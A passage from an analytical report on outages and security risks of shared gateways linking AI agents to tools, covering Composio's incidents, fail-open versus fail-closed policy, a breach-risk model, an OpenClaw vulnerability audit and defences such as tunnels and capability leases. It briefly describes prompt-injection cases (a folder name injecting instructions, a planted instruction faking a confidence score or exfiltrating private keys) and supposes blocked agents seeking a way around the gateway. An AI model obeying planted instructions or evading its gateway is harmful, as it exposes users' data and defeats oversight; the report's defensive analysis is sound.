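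Composio's dashboard was down for about 15 hours in May, but its reported uptime for the month was 99.97%, which equals about 13 minutes of downtime. Composio's *Dashboard down* (2026) classifies those 15 hours as "degraded performance". Customers comparing platforms should therefore read the incident notices as well as the uptime percentages.

### How dependencies add up

A shared layer depends on other companies' services. Suppose a tool call needs a cloud provider that works 99.9% of the time, a login provider that works 99.8% of the time and a sandbox provider that works 99.5% of the time. If all three are necessary and fail independently, the call can succeed only when all of them are working:

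0.999 × 0.998 × 0.995 ≈ 0.992

The combined availability is 99.2%, or about 5.7 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The sandbox provider alone would account for 3.6 hours. For parts this reliable, adding the failure rates (0.1% + 0.2% + 0.5%) gives almost the same answer. The gateway's own faults would add to this downtime.

A backup can help a lot if it is fully separate. Suppose a company has a second route for its tool calls, with the same availability but three different providers. Both routes would be down together for less than three minutes a month. If both used the same cloud provider, that would rise to about 45 minutes, nearly all from that provider's failures.

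Composio's record includes failures of all three types of provider:

- On 20 October 2025, an AWS outage took down its APIs, tool execution and MCP server for over two hours, according to Composio's *Production down*. Errors returned later that day and continued for about 13 hours.
- On 2 June 2026, a failure at E2B stopped some users from creating sandboxes for 24 minutes. E2B's *Previous incidents* (2026) lists three earlier periods of sandbox downtime in the first half of March.
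- On 16 July 2026, a failure at WorkOS, a login provider, affected the dashboard, Connect MCP and the command-line program. This was the partial outage of 2 hours 37 minutes.

Composio's tool search also uses language models from outside providers, and a slowdown at one of them in May delayed some searches during a period of about 11 hours. Composio reported that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 disrupted the Outlook tools for 26 hours but did not affect the other tools. The number of agents that stop depends on whether the failed service supports one tool or the shared layer itself.

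Separate tools can also share a provider without their users realising it. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 listed MCP servers and reached 76, of which 65 (86%) were behind Cloudflare's network. That percentage is probably too high for MCP servers in general, because 56 of the 76 were on one hosting platform, Smithery. But at least nine of the other 20 were also behind Cloudflare. A company with a backup tool from a different vendor could therefore lose both tools in one Cloudflare outage.

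Large providers also cause their own outages. Anthropic's *Issues with Code Execution Tool* (2026) describes a change on 14 February that caused errors in API requests that ran code. Anthropic had updated one service but not another, and the two versions were incompatible. The change went out at about 06:30 UTC. Anthropic posted its first public notice at 16:13 and released a fix by 16:39, about ten hours after the fault began. It doesn't say how many requests failed. As at Composio in April, the fault existed long before the company announced a problem, and both companies promised better automatic alerts.

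### Should the gateway block or allow calls it can't check?

Sometimes the gateway is running but can't reach the service that evaluates its policies. It can then fail closed, blocking every call it can't check, or fail open, letting some or all of them through. This choice exists only for the policy check. If the vault is down, most calls fail anyway because the gateway has no credential to attach.

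The usual advice in security is to fail closed. The Universe of Discourse's *On failing open* (2009) gives the example of a login page that can't reach the password-checking server. The page should refuse everyone, because it can't tell a correct password from a wrong one. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to cause outages, since anyone who could overload the policy service could switch off its checks. The LiteLLM flaw that let requests continue after a failed key check was an accidental case of failing open.

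But failing closed can turn a small fault into a large outage. On 12 June 2025, Google added a policy with blank fields to Service Control, the system that checks API requests against policies and quotas. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the policy spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control in every region. Google had released the faulty code region by region, but the fault didn't show because only a policy change could trigger it. Google later promised to make Service Control fail open, according to a copy of its report that Ventrata posted. This is reasonable for a quota, because an unchecked request may only let a customer exceed a usage limit, but an unchecked refund or database deletion could do much more harm.

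Blocking a call can be dangerous. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that denying access may no longer be a sufficient rule for safety now that software controls cars and planes. Agents can face the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent is trying to revoke a leaked token, blocking the call leaves the token working.

A third option is to keep using the last rules that worked. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now prefers it where possible, according to a May 2026 post quoted in sysdesign-wiki, a collection of engineering notes. Where it has no such rules, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether to fail open or closed. A gateway could store a copy of its policy and evaluate calls locally during an outage. The copy would still block a $900 refund, but it might allow calls from an employee who had lost access minutes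 earlier, so it should expire quickly. Running totals are harder to handle this way because an old total leaves out the latest refunds.

The best choice depends on the harm a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could reverse it. The Coder Cafe describes a service that approves machine reboots and rejects them if it can't get the information it needs, but suggests that an online shop might let traffic through to stay open. For a company's agents, the rules could look like this:

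| Tool call | What to do when the policy service is unreachable |
|---|---|
| Searching public documentation | Allow and log |
| Reading customer records | Use the stored rules for a few minutes, then block |
| Sending a refund, emailing an outsider or deleting data | Block, or hold until the service returns |
| Revoking a leaked token or stopping a runaway job | Allow for a short list of callers chosen in advance |

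Being read-only isn't enough to put a call in the first row, because an agent that reads confidential data may later leak it. The company has to store this table in the gateway, because the gateway can't fetch it from a policy service that is down.

When the gateway blocks a call because of an outage, it should return an error that distinguishes the outage from a refusal and includes a retry time. Otherwise, the agent may report that the user lacks permission, add to any overload by retrying immediately, or look for a way around the gateway.

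## Is one shared layer safer than many separate connections?

The answer depends on how often attackers break into each arrangement and how many organisations each break-in exposes. A simple model with hypothetical numbers shows how the two interact.

### A simple model of the risk

Suppose 1,000 organisations each manage their own connections between agents and tools, and each has a 2% chance of a breach in any year. On average, 20 of them have a breach each year.

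Now suppose all 1,000 use one platform, which has a 5% chance of a breach each year. If a breach exposes every customer, an average of 50 organisations are exposed a year. If it exposes only a tenth of them, the average is 5, a quarter of the figure for separate connections, but those exposures come from a breach that happens on average one year in 20 and exposes 100 organisations at once.

Let *p* be the yearly chance of a breach for an organisation with separate connections, *q* the yearly chance of a breach at the platform, and *f* the fraction of customers that a platform breach exposes. Sharing lowers the average number of exposed organisations when

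q × f < p

With these numbers, sharing helps if a breach exposes less than 40% of the customers (0.02 ÷ 0.05).

| Arrangement | Organisations exposed by one breach | Average exposed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate connections | 1 | 20 |
| One platform, *f* = 100% | 1,000 | 50 |
| One platform, *f* = 40% | 400 | 20 |
| One platform, *f* = 10% | 100 | 5 |

The first and third rows have the same average, but their worst years are very different. If the separate breaches are independent, they will expose between 10 and 30 organisations in nearly every year. A shared platform can go years without exposing any, then expose 400 at once.

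A company that cares only about its own data can mostly ignore this difference, because its yearly risk is 2% either way. The difference matters more to a service such as GitHub, which might have to cancel tokens for all 400 organisations at once. It also matters to the company during an incident, when it would compete with 399 others for the platform's help.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats *q* as fixed, but a store of 1,000 organisations' credentials is a more attractive target than a store of one organisation's. If a breach exposes a tenth of the customers, *q* could rise from 5% to 20% before sharing lost its advantage. However, a large platform can afford better security than most of its customers, which would lower *q*. The incidents of 2026 don't show which effect is larger.

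Customers can also leak their own platform keys, so how they handle those keys can matter more than the platform's security. If *r* is the yearly chance of such a leak, a customer's total risk is roughly *r + q × f*. With *r* at 1% and *f* at 10%, the platform's customers suffer about 15 exposures a year instead of 5. If *r* rises to 1.5%, sharing is no better than separate connections.

A key's settings determine how much a leak exposes. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that groups permitted tools into profiles. If the operator doesn't tie a key to a profile, whoever holds the key can ask for any profile. A key tied to Tuskira's sample profile for automated build jobs can use only one tool.

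Separate connections are also less independent than they are in the model, because many organisations run the same software. The LiteLLM flaws affected every gateway whose operator hadn't updated it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) reports that two compromised versions of LiteLLM were available for download for about 40 minutes in March 2026. Such a release can expose many organisations at once, even though each runs its own gateway.

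Finally, *f* depends on what counts as exposure. At Composio, the confirmed leaks affected about 0.3% of active connections, but every customer had to replace its keys. A company that mainly fears theft and one that mainly fears disruption would therefore use very different values of *f*.

### An audit of a local agent

Many teams with separate connections run their agents on employees' computers. Pogorelec writes that a team with several coding agents usually copies credentials into each agent's configuration files, on every laptop and build machine. Anyone who obtains one of those files has the credentials in it.

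The agent may also have flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw can use the command line, files, browser, messaging apps and stored passwords with the full privileges of the person who starts it. Its parts share those privileges, so no internal boundary stops a fault in one part from affecting the others.

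The researchers collected all 602 security advisories that OpenClaw's maintainers published between 31 January and 15 May 2026, almost six a day. They could recover the faulty code for 446. The maintainers had rated 12 of those as critical and 134 as high severity. The most common type of flaw, described in 77 advisories, let someone bypass an authorisation check. Flaws in another 31 let a request reach files outside the permitted folder, and flaws in 30 let an attacker run commands.

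Even a cautious model does not protect against some of these flaws. In one, the agent copied the name of a project folder into the model's instructions without cleaning it, so whoever named the folder could add their own instructions. In another, a web address that the agent used for messaging could appear in an error message and reveal a secret.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. They used advisories from before 1 April to write new rules for two common scanners, then tested the rules on 217 later advisories. The rules raised the share of flaws found from 21.7% to 66.8% with one scanner and from 13.8% to 75.1% with the other. These figures are generous, because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the fix later changed.

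On the current version of OpenClaw, the scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 from each and found that only three in each sample matched the problem the rule was meant to detect. A company could therefore use these rules to guide a manual review, but would waste a lot of time investigating every warning.

The audit is good evidence that an agent can be risky without any shared platform. It doesn't show that local agents are riskier than hosted ones, because the operator of a hosted platform can fix a flaw in its own servers without publishing an advisory. More people may also have looked for flaws in OpenClaw because it is popular. The study covers one agent and doesn't count break-ins, so it can't be used to estimate *p*.

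### A local agent with explicit permissions

A local agent doesn't have to use all of its user's privileges. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that checks each tool call on the user's machine and then allows it, denies it or asks a person.

The user or the surrounding application chooses one of four modes. "Read-only" and "plan" block changes to files. "Workspace-write" allows edits inside a project and asks about broad shell or network commands. "Full-access" allows most actions but still blocks the most dangerous ones. The runtime applies its fixed safety rules first, then any restrictions on the current job, then the application's own rules, and finally the mode's rules. It rejects malformed calls and calls to unknown tools.

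This design limits what a misled model can do, and it does not create a central store of credentials. The main drawback is that somebody has to write rules for every machine and respond to confirmation requests. If no rule matches a call, the runtime requests confirmation from a person only if the tool's settings require it, and otherwise allows the call. A mistake in those settings could therefore let a risky call through.

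One of the examples has a more basic weakness. A support agent is allowed to send a reply automatically if its confidence is at least 0.9, but the model writes the confidence value as part of the call, so a planted instruction could make it write 0.95.

Jin and colleagues report no measurements of security or speed. They also assume that the runtime and operating system work correctly, so a flaw like those in OpenClaw could defeat the permission checks.

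### Encryption keys held by the customer

A platform normally controls the keys that encrypt its vault. At Composio, a master key in Amazon's key management service protects a separate key for each customer project, and that key protects the project's tokens. Someone who steals only the database can't read the tokens. But Composio's software has to decrypt them to make calls, so an intruder who controls that software may be able to decrypt them too.

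After the May breach, Composio listed changes to expect over the following week, including a move towards letting customers hold their own encryption keys. Writing for the company on 9 September, O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, reports that this option has shipped, though customers have to ask for it and set it up with Composio's help. O'Leary doesn't say when it became available or how many customers use it. O'Leary also cites a penetration test of Composio's web app, developer APIs and software libraries, but doesn't say whether it covered the new option.

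The customer runs a proxy in its own cloud account and keeps the master key in its own key management service. Composio stores the encrypted credentials but can't decrypt them, because only the proxy handles them in readable form. An intruder who copied Composio's entire vault would get no usable credentials from these customers.

The customer has to keep the proxy running, since calls fail without it. The customer also has to trust the rest of Composio's platform, which checks permissions and routes calls. If an intruder took over that part of the platform, the proxy might attach real credentials to the intruder's calls. O'Leary doesn't describe any checks the proxy makes to prevent this.

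O'Leary adds that revoking the master key makes every credential "go dead immediately". This is true only of the encrypted copies, not of a readable token that an intruder has already obtained. Software that keeps decrypted keys in memory can also delay the effect. AWS warns of this delay in its own system for customer-held keys, where a service that already has a data key can keep using it until its cache expires. For Amazon's S3 file storage, that can take a few minutes.

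Customer-held keys can also help detect intrusions. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes a similar option for chats, projects and files, in which the customer's cloud provider logs every use of the key. A customer could notice a sudden rise in decryption even if an intruder had altered Anthropic's logs.

Besides credentials, Composio by default stores the full contents of each call and its result for up to a year. Even if a customer's Gmail token is well protected, the platform's logs could therefore contain a year of email text. The customer can turn this storage off for new calls, but existing records remain until they expire.

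### Tools on the customer's own machines

The customer can also run the tools itself while another company runs the model's loop. Anthropic announced this arrangement as a public beta in May 2026, in *New in Claude Managed Agents*. The customer's machine runs a program called a worker, which collects tool calls from a queue at Anthropic, carries them out and returns the results. The worker needs only outgoing web connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming ones. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI added local execution to its agent software in April, but without the same split between a hosted loop and local tools.

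With this design, an intruder who breaks into Anthropic's sandboxes doesn't find the customer's files there, and another tenant's code can't reach them by escaping its sandbox. The customer's own firewall controls where the code can connect.

But the model has to read the results of its tool calls, so some of the customer's data still passes through Anthropic. The worker also carries out whatever calls arrive in the queue, so an intruder who controlled the loop could send harmful ones. The damage would depend on the permissions the customer had given the worker.

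The customer takes on much of the security work that Anthropic would otherwise do. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox or separate the tools inside it from each other. The customer has to restrict outgoing traffic, protect the key that gives the worker access to its queue, and manage the data the tools leave behind. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* tells customers to keep their main API key off the worker's machine, because the agent's tool calls could read it. A customer can pay a company such as Modal or Vercel to run the sandboxes instead, but then has to trust that company too.

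Running tools locally can expose sensitive files. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59807* (2026) reports that a missing check in Composio's developer software let a planted instruction make the software upload sensitive files to storage that the attacker controlled. These could include the private keys used to log in to servers. Moving tools to the customer's machine helps only if that machine, or the sandbox on it, holds little worth stealing.

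### Private tunnels

A hosted agent may need a database or ticketing system inside a company's network. The company could expose that system's MCP server to the public internet, where attackers can find it by scanning. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels* describes an alternative in which a program inside the company's network opens an outgoing connection and Anthropic sends tool calls back through it.

The tunnel runs on Cloudflare's network and has three layers of protection. The outer encrypted connection accepts only Anthropic's systems. An inner one runs from Anthropic to a proxy in the company's network, so Cloudflare can't read the calls or their results, though it can still see the timing and volume of the traffic and the network address it comes from. Each MCP server should also require an OAuth token.

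The tunnel stops outsiders from reaching the MCP server, but it doesn't protect the server from an intruder at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Architecture and components* clarifies that "outbound-only" refers to which side opens the connection. Requests still travel into the company's network, and a firewall that checks only for incoming connections won't detect them. The company therefore has to limit which internal addresses the proxy can reach.

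Tunnels also add a dependency. In November 2026 they were still a research preview. Anthropic made no commitment to uptime or support, and Cloudflare made no commitment to the connection's availability. If either company has an outage, the agent loses the tools behind the tunnel. That may be acceptable for a tool that searches internal documents, but a tunnel would be a poor choice for a process that has to run every hour.

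### Tokens and leases that only one caller can use

An ordinary access token works for anyone who has it. A token bound to one caller also requires the caller to sign each request with a particular private key, and the receiving service checks the signature. Someone who finds the token in a log can't use it without the key. If the token also expires within minutes, someone who steals both has little time to use them.

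Token binding works only if the outside service supports it and the caller protects its private key. A gateway would hold the keys for all its users' tokens, and an intruder who takes over the gateway can have it sign requests. Binding therefore mainly protects against copied tokens.

O'Leary writes that Composio's API now withholds access tokens, refresh tokens and client secrets to prevent them from being copied. If this works as described, it closes the route Morag used to obtain credentials with a single request. Someone with a stolen Composio key could still make calls through the platform, but only until the customer deleted the key. Developers can no longer use a token directly with the outside service.

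*ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a gap in OAuth, which can show that an agent may call a server but not that the software answering the call is still the software the agent's owner trusted. An attacker may have replaced it, or the provider may have gone back to a version with a known flaw.

The system issues a capability lease, a signed permission for one limited action by one caller on one verified workload. The workload is the program, container or virtual machine that will run the tool. Before a risky call, a verifier checks evidence about the workload's current state. The lease then records the caller's key, the approved workload, the permitted tool, the limits on its arguments and an expiry time. A gate on the provider's side checks all of these details immediately before the tool runs.

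The full system blocked all 190 attacks in one test and allowed all 30 harmless calls. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

| Part removed | Attacks that succeeded | What the attackers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the caller's identity | 20 | Reuse a copied token or another client's lease |
| Limit on the age of the workload check | 20 | Use a workload that had changed since the check |
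| Limits on onward connections | 30 | Send the call through an undeclared proxy |
| Verification of the workload | 30 | Substitute or compromise the workload |
| Signed record of the action | 40 | Omit or forge the record |

Each part blocked attacks that the others missed. The counts depend on how many attacks of each type the researchers wrote, so they don't show which part matters most in practice.

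The age limit on workload checks has to be very short to stop a quick substitution. When the system accepted checks up to 50 milliseconds old, it blocked every attack that changed the workload after the check. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it blocked 60% of them, and with five seconds it blocked none. Checking a workload once, when an agent connects, therefore does little to protect a call the agent makes an hour later.

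In a separate test, the slowest 5% of normal calls took at least 15.34 milliseconds with the full system, compared with 12.20 milliseconds with OAuth alone. This difference is uncertain because each figure comes from only 40 calls. The equivalent figure was 17.30 milliseconds for a simpler system that checked the workload only at connection, although that system did less work. The main tests simulated the workload checks, which may be slower on real hardware.

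Ding and colleagues assume that the verifier, the lease issuer and the gate are secure and that no call can bypass the gate. Leases might have stopped calls to the malicious tools that the intruder registered at Composio, but only if the verifier measured the tool definitions and the platform's repair systems could not approve new definitions.

### Separate groups of tenants

A platform can divide its customers into groups so that a breach of one group doesn't expose the others. In the illustrative model, ten equal groups would reduce *f* from 100% to 10%, as long as a breach stayed within one group.

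But dividing the customers can create more targets. Suppose each of the ten groups has an independent 5% chance of a breach each year. An average of 10 × 5% × 100 = 50 organisations would then be breached each year, the same as before. The largest single breach is much smaller, but the chance of at least one breach in a year rises from 5% to about 40%. Dividing the customers lowers the average only if it makes each group harder to break into than the original platform was.

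The risk also depends on how the platform separates the groups. Composio separates them by project, and each project has its own connected accounts, tokens and API keys. O'Leary recommends that a company with customers of its own create a project for each of them. A leaked key then exposes one customer instead of all of them, but the company has more keys and settings to manage.

Composio keeps projects separate by adding a project filter to every database query. A query without the filter could return another project's data, and an intruder with control of the database could ignore the filter. Separate databases and encryption keys would contain more failures, but would cost more to run. Composio has moved its triggers to a separate database, though it did this to prevent outages.

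A customer that wants the strongest separation can run its own copy of the platform. No other tenant shares that copy, so a breach of Composio's hosted service doesn't directly expose the customer's data. However, the customer must maintain the system and still trust Composio's code.

Anthropic recommends a similar division for customers who run untrusted code on their own machines. If each user has a separate environment, a stolen worker key gives access to one user's sessions instead of a shared queue.

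### A second check at the destination

The service that receives a call can check it again instead of relying on the gateway's decision. Anthropic's *MCP tunnels security* recommends OAuth on every MCP server behind a tunnel, even though the tunnel already authenticates the connection. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* also argues for enforcement beyond the gateway.

A second check, made by the tool itself, can limit the damage when the gateway's check fails. When LiteLLM's fallback let callers through without a valid key, a tool that required its own user token could still have refused them, unless the gateway attached a stored token automatically. A payment service could likewise enforce its own daily limit on refunds, so that an agent couldn't get around the gateway's limit by opening new sessions.

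The second check can't tell users apart if the gateway calls the service through a shared service account. It can if the gateway uses each user's own token, but an intruder who controls the gateway may have those tokens too. The check then limits the intruder to what the tokens permit, which is still better than unrestricted access to the service.

Someone also has to keep both sets of rules consistent. If the gateway allows refunds up to $500 and the payment service allows only $300, agents will keep requesting refunds that the payment service rejects. The company may be unable to add checks to a service that another company runs.

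### Rehearsed revocation

Fast revocation limits how long an intruder has access, whereas the other designs mostly limit what the intruder can reach. To revoke access quickly, a company needs a list of every credential, where each copy is, who can cancel it and which agents will stop working without it. It can then practise with test accounts and measure how long revocation takes.

Anthropic's guidance for a suspected tunnel breach is a useful basis for such a rehearsal because it lists the steps in order. The customer stops the tunnel, disconnects the MCP servers from its agents and archives the tunnel, which cancels the tunnel's token. It then informs Anthropic, replaces the credentials that the affected servers issued, and reviews the logs before restoring the service, because restoring it sooner might let the intruder back in.

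The rehearsal should test whether the old credentials have stopped working. Deleting a connected account at Composio doesn't cancel the token at the outside service unless the customer turns on an option to do so, and some services don't support cancellation requests. Cancelling the key that Anthropic's workers use takes effect on the worker's next call.

Automation helps when keys must be revoked for many accounts. After the Composio breach, the AI company Hatz AI disabled its Composio integrations and used a program to revoke keys for every connected account where possible, according to its *Composio Tool Deprecation*. Hatz AI did this as a precaution, after Composio had first indicated that Hatz AI wasn't affected. Hatz AI doesn't report how long this took or how many keys it couldn't revoke.

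Rehearsals take staff time and can interrupt agents if something goes wrong. They are also less useful against fast attacks. If a company cuts the time it takes to revoke access from a day to an hour, an intruder has much less time to explore its code repositories, but an hour may be enough to copy an entire mailbox.
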